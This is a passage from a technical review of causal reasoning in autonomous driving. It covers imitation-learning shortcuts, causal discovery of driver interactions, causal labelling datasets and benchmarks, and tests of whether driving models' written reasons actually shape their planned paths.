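*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studies this mismatch in CARLA, where the usual teacher is a rule-based program that can read the simulator's exact state. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the student sees an image of a clear road and is told to brake. The student can fit this example only by linking the braking to something visible, perhaps the van. The pedestrian is a hidden common cause, like the courtesy of the driver behind in the merge example.

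The researchers restricted the teacher to what the student's sensors could detect, so the teacher no longer reacts to pedestrians or traffic lights outside the camera's view. It also drives more slowly in heavy rain or at night, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path, because the student can't measure their speed exactly.

They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from the new teacher. The student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 m. The new teacher drove about as well as the old one, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier for the student to learn from.

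Changing how the student received its target points raised the two scores further, to 42.1 and 89.3. It also made the car stray from its route more often, because the old shortcut had been steering it back after mistakes.

In a town absent from the training data, the best student still scored only about 4 on a similar scale, compared with 58.5 for the original teacher. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations, since human drivers react to things that a car's cameras miss and nobody can reprogram them to ignore those things.

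### Obstacles that policies recognize only in familiar form

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, tested whether policies avoid obstacles because they block the road or because they look like the ones in training. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. Across seven learned policies, these changes cut the success rate by an average of 22.8%. A rule-based driver extended to handle the new scenarios lost only 1.8%, so the changed routes were still drivable.

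A policy called PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failures. On the standard construction-site routes, it scored 100 on a measure that combines driving score and success rate, but it scored zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. Another policy, TransFuser++, fell from 33 to zero when they removed the main sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone normally would. These policies had learned to change lane for a familiar arrangement of objects, whether or not it blocked the lane.

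In the standard version of one scenario, an emergency vehicle takes the ego car's right of way. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary car, PlanT 2.0 and a third policy, SimLingo, collided more often. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles fail to yield.

The policies did better in other tests. Most drove normally past irrelevant objects, and the four strongest lost only 7.2% on average when they had to slow or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance. CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects, which makes them easier to memorize than the objects in real recordings. Because CARLA is only partly realistic, the results may not carry over to real roads, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

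### Deleting irrelevant road users from a forecast

Forecasting networks can rely on the wrong cues too. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by deleting road users that a human driver would have ignored. Five people labelled each 20-second scene, marking every road user whose presence would influence a human driving the ego car. They were told to include doubtful cases. A single vote was enough to make a road user a causal agent, and about 24% of the causal agents had only one. Including so many doubtful cases makes it more likely that the unmarked road users were irrelevant.

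The researchers deleted all the remaining road users and had several networks forecast the ego vehicle's path again. Since the deleted road users supposedly had no effect on it, the recorded path is still the correct forecast. The error is the average distance between that path and the closest of six predicted paths.

Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by 0.07 to 0.23 m on average, or 25–38% of its original size. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. In one of these, a network predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. In another, the ego was predicted to slow down after the deletion left the road emptier. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks partly use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though they also receive a map.

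The 25–38% figure includes improvements as well as losses in accuracy. About 43% of the forecasts became more accurate after the deletion. For one network, MultiPath++, the error changed by an average of 0.141 m, counting both increases and decreases, but the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, or 5%. This looks more like instability than heavy reliance on misleading cars.

The test also removes most road users from the scene, because causal agents are a small minority. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones, the change fell to 8–16%. Averaged over the networks, it was 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m when they deleted the causal agents, so the networks distinguish between the two groups fairly well.

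Training can reduce this sensitivity. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training cut one network's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 m and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. Using the whole training set instead of a tenth of it reduced the relative change from 37% to 25%.

### Deleting objects from camera images

A policy that works from camera images has no list of road users to delete from, so *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) edited the images. The researchers used an image generator to erase about 3,000 objects from 210 nuScenes scenes, one at a time, and fill in a plausible background. They then gave the edited images to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images into written reasoning and a driving path.

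The model produces several possible paths for each image. The researchers averaged these into one path and measured how far it moved after each edit:

AD = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ p_t(edited) − p_t(original) ‖

where p_t is the average predicted position at time step t and T is the number of steps. Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 m on average, a traffic light by 0.48 m and a car by 0.35 m. Red lights had a much larger effect than green ones (0.76 and 0.23 m), as they should.

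In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked as more influential than one stepping into the self-driving car's path.

However, these rankings are unreliable. When the researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. Much of the measured movement may therefore come from randomness in the model's paths. To judge a shift of 0.35 m, we would need to know how far the path moves between two runs on the same unedited image.

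Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object, but random variation would also give a figure near 50%. The test was also unusual in that the model received a single still image, with every camera except the front one blanked out.

Even without the noise, erasing one object at a time can miss important causes. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and two traffic lights are red, the car should still stop if any one of the three is erased. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), which erases the object that a model names in its reasoning, reports the related difficulty that most examples in one driving dataset had no single removable object to explain the manoeuvre.

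### When a changed forecast is right

A forecast that changes after a deletion isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose the ego is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes. The ego will probably have to brake a few seconds later, so a network that forecasts eight seconds ahead should take the first car into account. But Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to trace such chains, and here would expect them to mark only the car directly in front of the ego. Their test can therefore count a good forecast as an error.

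A road user can also be informative without influencing anyone. For example, cars waiting in the next lane can indicate a red light. If the dataset doesn't record the light, removing those cars should make a network's forecast worse, even though labellers wouldn't mark them as causal agents. This explanation is less likely for the networks in this test, because they received traffic signals and a map.

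Deletion can also leave misleading traces. If someone deletes a stopped car but keeps the recorded path of a cyclist who swerved around it, the swerve is still evidence of an obstacle, so it is reasonable for a network to respond to it.

Whether such a cue is dangerous depends on how it is used. A model can use cars waiting in the next lane to make good forecasts as long as drivers keep obeying the lights. But a driving policy that uses those cars instead of the light would follow them through a red light if they ran it.

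A better test would keep the distant car and change its behavior. In a simulator, an engineer could make that car, the first in the queue, brake in one run and hold its speed in another, then check whether and when the ego's forecast changes.

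## Finding who influences whom from recorded movements

Researchers can't experiment with traffic on public roads, so they use causal discovery to infer who influenced whom from recorded tracks of each vehicle's position and speed over time. The output is a directed graph in which each vehicle is a node, and an arrow from one vehicle to another means the first one's movements changed the second one's.

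A finer graph uses single actions as nodes. In a merge, one arrow might run from "the ego crosses the lane line" to "the driver behind brakes", and a later one from that braking to "the ego speeds up". To turn this into a graph of vehicles, an analyst draws an arrow from one vehicle to another whenever any action of the first influenced any action of the second. A planner mainly needs the arrows that start at the ego. The mutual-information score can't identify them because it is the same in both directions.

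### Statistical tests on recorded tracks

*Survey and Evaluation of Causal Discovery Methods for Time Series* (Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier, 2022) sorts the available methods into seven families. The best known comes from the economist Clive Granger, who proposed checking whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another.

Suppose a van is driving ahead of a car. Let x_t be the van's acceleration at time t and y_t the car's. The analyst fits two regressions, one that uses only the car's own past and one that adds the van's:

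y_t = Σ_i a_i y_{t−i} + e_t

y_t = Σ_i a′_i y_{t−i} + Σ_i b_i x_{t−i} + e′_t

The score is G = ln[Var(e) / Var(e′)], which increases the more the van's past reduces the prediction error. If the error variance falls from 0.50 to 0.30, G is about 0.51. A significance test then checks whether chance could explain the improvement. Repeating the procedure with the two vehicles swapped tests for an arrow in the other direction.

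A common cause can make this test give a false result. If both drivers slow down for a lower speed limit and the van reaches the sign first, the van's past motion will predict the car's slowing even if the car's driver ignored the van. To avoid this, the analyst has to include every common cause in both regressions. Anticipation can also make the test find influence in the wrong direction. A driver who sees a queue over the roof of the vehicle ahead may brake before that vehicle does, and her past motion then helps to predict its braking.

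Another family of methods relies on conditional independence. The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed, links every pair of variables and then removes links. For example, suppose three cars drive in a row, and the second reacts to the first while the third reacts only to the second. The first car's past movements correlate with the third car's current ones. But that correlation disappears among moments when the second car did the same thing, so the algorithm deletes the link between the first and the third. For time series, each variable appears once per time step, and links can only point forward in time.

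This method assumes that the data include all common causes and that influences never cancel out exactly. Driving can violate the second assumption. If a driver keeps a perfectly constant gap to the van, her adjustments cancel the effect of the van's speed on the gap. The recorded gap then has no correlation with the van's speed, and the algorithm may treat the two as unrelated.

LiNGAM, by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues, uses the shape of the random variation to find the direction of an arrow. It assumes that effects are linear, that the graph has no loops, that there are no hidden common causes and that the random variation doesn't follow a normal distribution. For example, let x be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let y = x + e, where e is also −1 or +1 with equal probability and independent of x. If we regress y on x, the leftover part is e, which doesn't depend on x. If we regress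 x on y, the best prediction is y/2. The leftover part is zero when y is −2 or +2, but −1 or +1 when y is 0. Since this leftover part depends on y, the analyst can reject the arrow from y to x. If x and e were normally distributed, the leftover part would be independent of the predictor in both regressions, so this test couldn't determine the direction.

The non-Gaussian condition is probably easy to meet, because driving consists of long steady stretches broken by hard braking. The condition that influences form no loops is harder to meet, because two drivers negotiating a merge may respond to each other within the same time step.

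When applied to time series, these methods usually need the links to stay the same throughout the recording, an assumption called stationarity. But a driver may ignore the van for 20 seconds while it is far ahead, react to it for three, and then change lane and stop reacting to it.

### How these methods did on real traffic

*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) compares ten causal discovery methods on two sets of real driving data and one synthetic set. Each scene has two cars in a convoy and a third that drives independently. The correct graph has a single arrow, from the lead car to the one behind it. The third car tests whether a method finds influence where there is none, as the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Causal Discovery* explains.

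The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of drawn arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of correct arrows that the method draws). With three cars there are six possible arrows and one correct one, so flipping a coin for each arrow gives an F1 of about 0.25. DYNOTEARS scored highest, at about 0.45, on 3,396 scenes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. It fits all the links at once and penalizes graphs with many arrows. The next best were a Granger test that takes all three cars into account, and TiMINo, which checks leftover variation for independence, much as LiNGAM does.

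An F1 of 0.45 is clearly better than guessing but too low to rely on. A method that found the correct arrow in every scene but also added two false ones would score 0.5.

Howard and Kunze attribute the poor results mainly to influence between drivers being sparse and intermittent. They also point to the short recordings. A car has seconds of data about the driver next to it, while an economist may have decades about an economy. Collecting more scenes would not fully solve this, because the aim is to find out who influenced whom in one particular scene.

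### Simulating the scene without one driver's action

Howard and Kunze instead answer counterfactual questions in a simulator. The first version of their method, which they later named SimCARS, appears in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*.

The program first divides each track into decisions. When a vehicle's acceleration or braking passes 0.2 m/s², the program marks the possible start of a decision to reach a new speed. It keeps the decision if the speed change lasts at least a second and amounts to at least 1 m/s. It then converts each decision into a target speed and a time by which to reach it, which a simple controller can carry out in the simulator.

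Suppose the van brakes and then the car behind it brakes. To test for an arrow between these two decisions, the program simulates four versions of the scene: both vehicles brake, only the van brakes, only the car brakes, or neither does. The most successful variant of the method checks only whether the two vehicles collide. It draws an arrow if they collide when only the van brakes, but not when both brake or neither does, because the car then had to brake as a result of the van braking.

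The van's action can also make the car's action possible. When the van speeds up and the car then does too, the program draws an arrow if the car would have hit the van by speeding up alone. If the vehicles collide even when neither acts, it draws no arrow, because the comparison can't separate the two decisions.

This variant scored 0.649 on the 3,396 scenes, about 0.2 above DYNOTEARS. A second variant rates each outcome by the time left before a collision, whether a collision occurs, and the car's speed. It scored only 0.514. Combining the two gave 0.643, and worked best at the setting that gave the rating the least weight. The combination took 3.16 seconds per scene on average, compared with 0.41 for DYNOTEARS.

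The collision test suits a convoy, where failing to brake often ends in a crash, but it would miss milder influence. If the ego merges and the driver behind slows to restore a comfortable gap, there may be no collision in any of the four versions, so the program would draw no arrow.

### Letting the other driver plan again

The second version drops the collision test. It removes one driver's action, lets the other driver plan again, and draws an arrow if the new plan differs enough from the old one. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) describes this version, which runs on a structural causal model of traffic. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) builds that model from known mechanics and a model of how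 drivers plan. Howard and Kunze wrote the traffic model's equations by hand partly because driving data may not suit causal discovery methods.

The simulated driver needs a goal, so the program first estimates what the real one cared about when she acted. It scores an outcome o as

R(o) = γ₀r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + γ₄r₄ + γ₅

The five r terms measure lane changes, distance to the vehicle ahead, a high final speed, a low final speed, and the absence of strong outside forces such as those in a collision. The weights γ are her "reward profile". To estimate them, the program simulates other actions she could have taken. It gives each simulated outcome a target value of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the real outcome, so outcomes closer to the real one get higher values. It then fits the weights to these values by linear regression.

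The program uses these weights to plan for her twice, first with the scene as recorded and then with the other driver continuing as he was before the action being tested. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold in target speed, lane or timing, the program draws an arrow from his action to hers.

Howard and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded merge from an on-ramp. A driver on the main road accelerates just before another merges into his lane. When the scene is simulated without that acceleration, the merging driver has to slow down before merging or risk a collision. The causal arrow therefore runs from the driver on the main road to the merging one. To study how the ego's merge affects others, an analyst would instead remove that merge and let the driver behind plan again.

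The new method's best F1 on 115 highD scenes was 0.768. The first version's collision test scored higher on the same scenes, but the new method was much more precise than the old outcome rating. In *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, Howard (2025) describes the two versions as similar in accuracy and the newer one as more expressive, since it can also suggest why a driver reacted.

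The scores from 2023 and 2025 aren't comparable. In the 2025 test, the correct answer is an undirected link between the two cars in the same lane, because the rear driver can also influence the front one by tailgating. A method that found only the wrong direction would still get full marks, so the 0.768 measures how well the program detects that two drivers interact and is little evidence of whether it can identify who influenced whom.

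### How the results depend on the driver model

Both versions can mistake a reason to react for the actual cause of a reaction. In the example of the drivers who slow for a lower speed limit, suppose the second would have slowed for the sign even if the van had not. In the first version's simulations, the vehicles collide if only the van slows, but not if both slow or neither does, so the program draws a false arrow. In the second version, the planner has no information about the sign. If the simulated driver slows because the van does, removing the van's slowing changes her plan and produces the same false arrow. The sign is a hidden confounder here, as it was for Granger's test.

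The reward profile also rests on the assumptions that the driver chose her action deliberately and that outcomes similar to hers were nearly as good for her. Suppose she gets too close to the van because she is looking at her phone. The regression may then produce a profile in which she cares little about distance, and the simulated driver would carry on even when the van brakes. Howard and colleagues want the profile to capture such momentary lapses, which makes sense for explaining that moment, but the profile would poorly predict what she does once she looks up.

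They also warn that leaving out one goal can distort the estimates of the others. If a driver moves right to take an exit and the model has no term for exits, the regression has to attribute the move to something else, such as a preference for lower speed. A missing term causes a more visible error in one of their own examples. The program correctly finds that two drivers probably interacted where a lane branches, but in both simulated versions the planned path veers off the road because the reward has no term for staying in the lane.

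A better planner would fix that failure, but the scores can't show how much to trust it elsewhere, because they would count this scene as a success. The program also estimates a driver's reward profile from an action she has already taken, so it suits the study of past events. A self-driving car about to merge would have to guess how the driver behind weighs distance against speed, because she has not yet acted.

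### Measuring influence while allowing for a hidden cause

Recent methods learn drivers' responses from data instead of using a hand-written planner. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses such a method to train groups of automated cars to merge from a ramp in simulated traffic. During training, the system estimates which automated cars influence each other and rewards a car for influencing others in ways that help the group.

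Each car can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or hold its speed. A network predicts car j's next action from what j observes, what car k just did, and a hidden context z. This context stands for conditions that affect all the cars, such as congestion further ahead, and a second network infers it from the last ten time steps. The influence of k on j is again a KL divergence:

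S_kj = Σ_a P(a | o_j, z, a_k) · ln [ P(a | o_j, z, a_k) / P̄(a | o_j, z) ]

where o_j is what j observes, a_k is what k actually did, and P̄ is the average prediction over all five actions that k could have taken. Suppose j brakes with a probability of 0.8 if k moves into its lane and 0.2 if k does anything else. The average is 0.32, and if we count only braking and not braking, the score is about 0.49. The context z stays fixed throughout, so if congestion would make j brake whatever k did, the score is close to zero.

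A short history can't fully determine the context z, so the system draws 64 plausible values of z and computes the score for each. It then divides each score by the average influence over all pairs of cars. It keeps an arrow from k to j only if the result has at least an 80% probability of being above 0.5.

Teng and colleagues state what must hold for this score to measure cause and effect. Two of the conditions are those of the adjustment formula: j's observation and the context must cover every common cause, and the data must contain enough examples of each action. j's recorded response to an action must also match how it would have responded if someone had forced that action. In a simulator, software chooses the automated cars' actions with some randomness, which provides examples of the alternatives. With recordings of people, it is much less certain that these conditions hold.

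The method was tested on three simulated vehicles, A, B and C, where B sometimes copies A's last action and C sometimes copies B's. All three also follow a hidden shared preference 60% of the time, so their actions correlate even without copying. A version of the method that left out the hidden context often inferred all four possible false influences. When B and C copied 20% of the time, the version that included it found both true influences and inferred each false one in at most 1% of cases.

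At a copying rate of 10%, it still found the true arrows in 95% and 91% of cases, but it also drew a false arrow from A to C in 68% of cases and one from C to B in 57%. Using a single best estimate of the context instead of 64 samples raised these false-arrow rates to 95% and 91%. Weak influence is therefore still hard to distinguish from a shared cause, even in a test designed around one.

That test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the hidden preference stayed the same throughout each run and the actions of all three vehicles kept revealing it. A human driver's willingness to let someone in may not show until the merge begins.

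Dividing by the average also causes a problem in scenes where nobody has much influence. Some pair will still be above average, and the system may draw an arrow for it if the 64 scores agree closely. This matters little for choosing which cars to reward, but an engineer looking for real influence would also need an absolute threshold.

The arrows seem to help the training. In medium traffic, replacing them with links between every pair of automated cars cut the share of successful merges from 50.7% to 23.0% and raised the crash rate from 2.7% to 16.0%. However, this shows only that the graph is useful, which it could be even if some arrows are wrong. The graph also covers only the automated cars. The simulated human drivers follow fixed rules, and the method doesn't estimate their reactions to a merging car.

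### A causal graph of lane changes

*From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* searches real recordings for links between features of a driver's situation. It uses DECI (Deep End-to-end Causal Inference), a method that trains neural networks to learn a graph and the equations for its arrows at the same time. The researchers described each situation in the highD recordings with 47 features, such as "gap to the vehicle ahead: very close". The 48th variable was whether the driver then changed lane to the left, changed to the right, or stayed.

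With 48 variables there are 2,256 possible arrows. The researchers gave DECI a table of forbidden arrows but didn't force it to include any. The manoeuvre comes last in time, so it can't cause any of the features, which rules out 47 arrows. Traffic density can't cause rush hour. Time to collision can't cause the gap or the relative speed, because it is computed from them. The researchers also asked a language model about doubtful directions, but made the final decisions themselves.

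These rules fixed the direction of many of the arrows that the researchers highlight. DECI's graph has arrows from rush hour to density, from the gap and relative speed to time to collision, and from time to collision to the manoeuvre. The rules forbade the reverse of each, so the data affected only whether the arrow was included. The arrows into time to collision also largely reflect arithmetic, because it is calculated from the gap and relative speed. The data had more influence on which features lead directly to a lane change and on how strong the effects are.

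In one estimate, changing the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raises the probability of a lane change by 0.451. The researchers checked this by adding a random variable as an extra common cause, which gave 0.455, and by using 80% of the data, which gave 0.445. When they replaced time to collision with a random variable, the effect almost vanished, as it should. These checks can expose an unstable estimate, but they can't rule out a hidden common cause. For example, a driver in a hurry may both close up on the vehicle ahead and change lane more readily. The researchers say that passing the checks doesn't prove causality.

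The meaning of an "effect" also depends heavily on timing. Changing sideways speed from "centred" to "moving right" raised the lane-change probability by 0.498, but a car that is moving sideways may already be changing lane. When the researchers used only data from before the sideways movement began, the effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell to between 0.07 and 0.09. Removing both features then barely changed forecast accuracy.

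The graph describes how a driver's surroundings, including nearby vehicles, affect her. If the self-driving car is directly ahead of her, its braking shortens her time to collision, and the graph gives an estimate of how much more likely she then is to change lanes. A planner needs this kind of estimate, but it is reliable only if the 47 features include every important common cause. The model's F1 of over 95% in the last three seconds before a car crosses the lane line doesn't show that they do, because a model can forecast well from correlations alone.

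### The missing answer key

None of these studies could check whether the influences it inferred between real drivers were correct, because recordings don't show how a driver would have responded if another driver had acted differently. Even a video of a driver looking straight at a merging car as she slows can't show whether she would have slowed anyway.

In the highD tests, the correct answers come from the layout of the scene. For the 2023 test, Howard and Kunze selected pairs of vehicles in the same lane whose speeds changed enough relative to each other, and assumed that the front driver influenced the rear one. They took the independent car from another lane. These assumptions are sensible but will sometimes be wrong, because the rear driver may have slowed for a sign, or the car in the other lane may have reacted to the convoy. A method that got such a scene right would score lower.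 The scores therefore measure agreement with a rule of thumb about convoys, and they don't cover merges.

In a simulator, the researcher decides who reacts to whom. *CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) is a simulated city built for this purpose, with weather, traffic lights and up to 12 cars per test scene. Some cars form leader-follower pairs, which a method has to find from the cars' movements. The traffic lights are confounders, and they also separate a pair when the leader gets through and a red light stops the follower.

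McDuff and colleagues compared this city with a simple version in which every car moves at a constant speed and there are no lights. The two discovery methods they tested generally did worse in the more realistic city. They also did worse when there were more cars and when fewer of them belonged to pairs. Real traffic is likely to be difficult in the same ways, since most drivers on a busy road don't influence each other at any given moment.

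But even a built-in answer needs checking. McDuff and colleagues create a pair by giving two cars the same list of actions and starting one ahead of the other. By the definition of cause used so far, the shared list is a common cause of both cars' movements. In the simple version, cars don't react to each other, so stopping the leader would presumably leave the follower's path unchanged. A method that looks for reactions would be right to draw no arrow between them, but the test would count that as a mistake. In the full city, cars brake for slower vehicles ahead whether or not they belong to a pair.

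A stricter test would rerun each scene with one car's action changed and draw an arrow from that car to every other car that then moves differently. CausalCity allows such experiments, and McDuff and colleagues suggest them for future work. They would show exactly which simulated drivers influence which others.

How much of that carries over to real roads depends on what the simulator gets right. Distances, speeds and braking limits follow known physics, so a simulation can show fairly reliably that a driver had to brake to avoid a crash. But someone has to write the rules that determine whether a simulated driver voluntarily makes room for a merging car, and McDuff and colleagues say theirs are still far from realistic. A method that fails in simulation, where the answers are known and the data are clean, is unlikely to work on the road, but success in simulation is weaker evidence. Researchers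 can also ask people to label causes in real recordings, though the labellers, too, can see only what happened.

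## Labels and language models as sources of causal links

Developers can also find out why a driver braked by asking someone who has watched the video. A viewer can use evidence missing from recorded positions and speeds, such as brake lights or a ball rolling into the road. Developers also get such explanations from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

### Causes labelled by people

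*CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,066 clips of real driving for which people labelled the causes of what happened. The clips come from an NVIDIA collection and last 20 seconds each. Each took between half an hour and two hours to label.

Labellers divide the behaviour of the ego car and each relevant road user into actions with a start and an end, such as following, yielding or changing lane. A "because of" link connects an action to its direct cause, such as another road user's action, a red light or a line of cones. Every stop, slowdown and yield needs this link, though labellers can enter "unknown". A looser "influenced by" link is for something, such as a speed-limit sign, that affected a road user's driving for a while without triggering a particular action.

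Links form a chain when the cause of an action is another action with a cause of its own. If the ego stops for a van that has stopped at a stop sign, the chain runs from the sign to the van to the ego. About 28% of the clips contain a chain of two or more links, and the longest chains have five links. Schmalfuss and colleagues deliberately picked complicated scenes, so chains are probably less common in ordinary traffic.

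The dataset has 3,749 "because of" links and 2,979 "influenced by" entries, but very few describe the ego's effect on anyone else. If links that name whom a road user is following or overtaking are also counted, 6,359 connections run from other road users, lights and objects to the ego, and only 70 run from the ego to something else. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because the ego responds to traffic lights but can't change them. The labelling instructions also direct attention to the ego's own actions. Still, Schmalfuss and colleagues found only two earlier driving datasets that record the ego's effect on others. Both rely on automatic labels, and one comes from work on a video world model.

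A second group of people reviewed every clip and returned it for rework until it passed. This catches careless mistakes, but a reviewer may accept a plausible link that they would not have drawn themselves. Schmalfuss and colleagues don't report how often two people working separately would draw the same links, or how any model scores against the labels. Scoring should be simple, because a program can compare a model's links with the human ones one at a time, whereas free text needs a judge.

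### Turning a scene into questions

*CausalDriveBench* reports scores for 7,285 questions about 815 moments from the nuScenes recordings. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first drafted a causal graph of each moment from two seconds of camera images, a map and the road users' speeds. The graph sorts visible things by their effect on the ego car. Something is "active" if removing it from those two seconds would have changed the ego car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if one realistic move within the next half second would make it active, as when a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. Everything else is a "distractor".

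Human reviewers then corrected 46% of the drafts, most often by changing a label from "cause" to "distractor". The language model therefore tended to label more things as causes than the reviewers did.

Other prompts turn the corrected graphs into questions on Pearl's three levels, plus a preliminary level called discovery. A discovery question might ask what is holding the car back. An association question might ask whether an eye-catching but irrelevant truck explains the car's behaviour. An intervention question might ask whether removing that truck would change anything. A counterfactual question might ask whether the car would have done the same if the light had been red.

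To see how the answers depend on the graph, suppose the ego is moving slowly toward a red light behind a slow car. Would it still be slow if the light were green? Let R be 1 if the light is red, B be 1 if the car ahead is slow, and S be 1 if the ego is slow. Either cause is enough, so

S = max(R, B)

Setting R to 0 leaves S = B, so the answer depends on why the car ahead is slow. If its driver is looking for a parking space, B stays at 1 and the ego car is still slow. If the driver is slowing for the same light, B = R, so B also becomes 0 and the ego car can speed up. The benchmark's rules therefore change everything downstream of the light and keep the rest as recorded. In the second case, a graph without an arrow from the light to the car ahead would give the wrong answer.

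The researchers tested three general-purpose vision-language models and ten vision-language-action models, which produce a driving path as well as text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. Guessing would score 45.8% overall.

| Model | All | Discovery | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6 | 78.7 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 65.0 |
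| ImpromptuVLA-7B (driving) | 69.3 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 85.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 82.7 | 61.4 |
| OpenREAD (driving) | 63.8 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 78.9 | 61.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | 36.9 | 36.1 | 21.7 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 55.5 |

On average, the models did better on intervention than on association, although Pearl's hierarchy would suggest the reverse. The levels use different types of question, and a model can score well on some types by habitually answering "no". On one association type, the driving model SimLingo scored 72% and Cosmos-Reason-2 scored 29%, yet SimLingo scored 34% overall. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read also counted as wrong, so a low score may be partly due to poor formatting.

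The 7,285 questions all concern what does or doesn't affect the ego. No arrow in the graphs starts at the ego, so presumably none of the questions tests its effect on others. One clean-up rule also turns every road user behind the ego into a distractor, on the grounds that following cars rarely affect how the car in front drives. That is reasonable for this benchmark, but the driver behind in the merge example would count as irrelevant.

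### Training a car to give reasons

NVIDIA trains driving models on causal labels, text that it calls a "chain of causation". *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short reason, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then computes a path for the next six seconds.

To record why a driver made a decision, labellers use an eight-second video clip that typically starts two and a half seconds before the car changes its behaviour. They first watch two seconds and list what might matter. They then watch the remaining six, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list of 15, and write a reason that uses the causes they have already listed. If they saw the whole clip before listing causes, they could attribute braking to a pedestrian who hadn't yet appeared when the driver decided to brake.

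People label roughly a tenth of the data this way. A vision-language model such as GPT-5 labels the rest by following similar steps, with the car's path and actions as extra input. NVIDIA used GPT-5 to grade the results with true-or-false questions, and its grades matched human ones 92% of the time. In this grading, the structured reasons scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

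The grading checks whether a careful viewer would accept the stated reason. Nobody asked the drivers why they acted, so if one slowed because she was unsure of her route, the labeller has to cite something visible or leave the cause open. The instructions also favour the nearest cause, so for a car third in line at a red light, the text should name the stopped car ahead and leave out the light. A model trained on this text gets little help in learning the earlier causes, which it needs to answer the question about the green light.

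Training on reasons seems to improve driving. In difficult cases, *Alpamayo-R1* planned paths up to 12% more accurately than a version trained on paths alone. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for good reasons, safe and accurate paths, and agreement between its reasons and paths. This raised the agreement score by 37%.

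These gains don't show that the written reason affects how the car drives. Learning to name the pedestrian may have taught the network to detect pedestrians in the images, and the part that computes the path could use that ability without using the written reason.

### Whether the stated reason drives the action

The camera images confound the link between the stated reasoning and the path. A pedestrian in view can produce both the words "stop for the pedestrian" and a path that stops, even if the path doesn't depend on the words. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring whether the reasoning and the path agree while the car is on the road. Such a monitor could catch contradictions, but agreement alone can't show that the reasoning caused the path, so testing for causation requires an intervention on the text.

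*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* carries out this intervention. The researchers keep the images fixed, replace the model's reason with an edited one and let the model compute its path again. One edit reverses or changes the decision, so "nudge left" becomes "nudge right". Because any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

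Δ = D(edited) − D(paraphrased)

where D is the average distance between the new path and the one that followed the original text. For scale, they also measure how far the path moves when they blank out the cameras. The table shows the results on 349 real driving events. Its last column gives the share of cases in which a model that announced a move to the left or right ended its path on that side.

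| Model | Decision changed (m) | Text deleted (m) | Cameras blanked (m) | Path matches stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 46% |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matches the text it generates, but changing that text affects the path less than deleting it does. The navigation instruction may explain the match, since "turn left" can produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. This is the same problem as in the logged merges. P(path | text) is high, but P(path | do(text)) depends much less on the text.

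The later Alpamayo model responds more to meaning. Three ways of changing its decision each moved the path by 14–19% of the camera effect. Only one of them had much effect on the tested version of Alpamayo-R1, which was trained without reinforcement learning. Rewarding agreement may therefore have given the text more influence, but two models are weak evidence.

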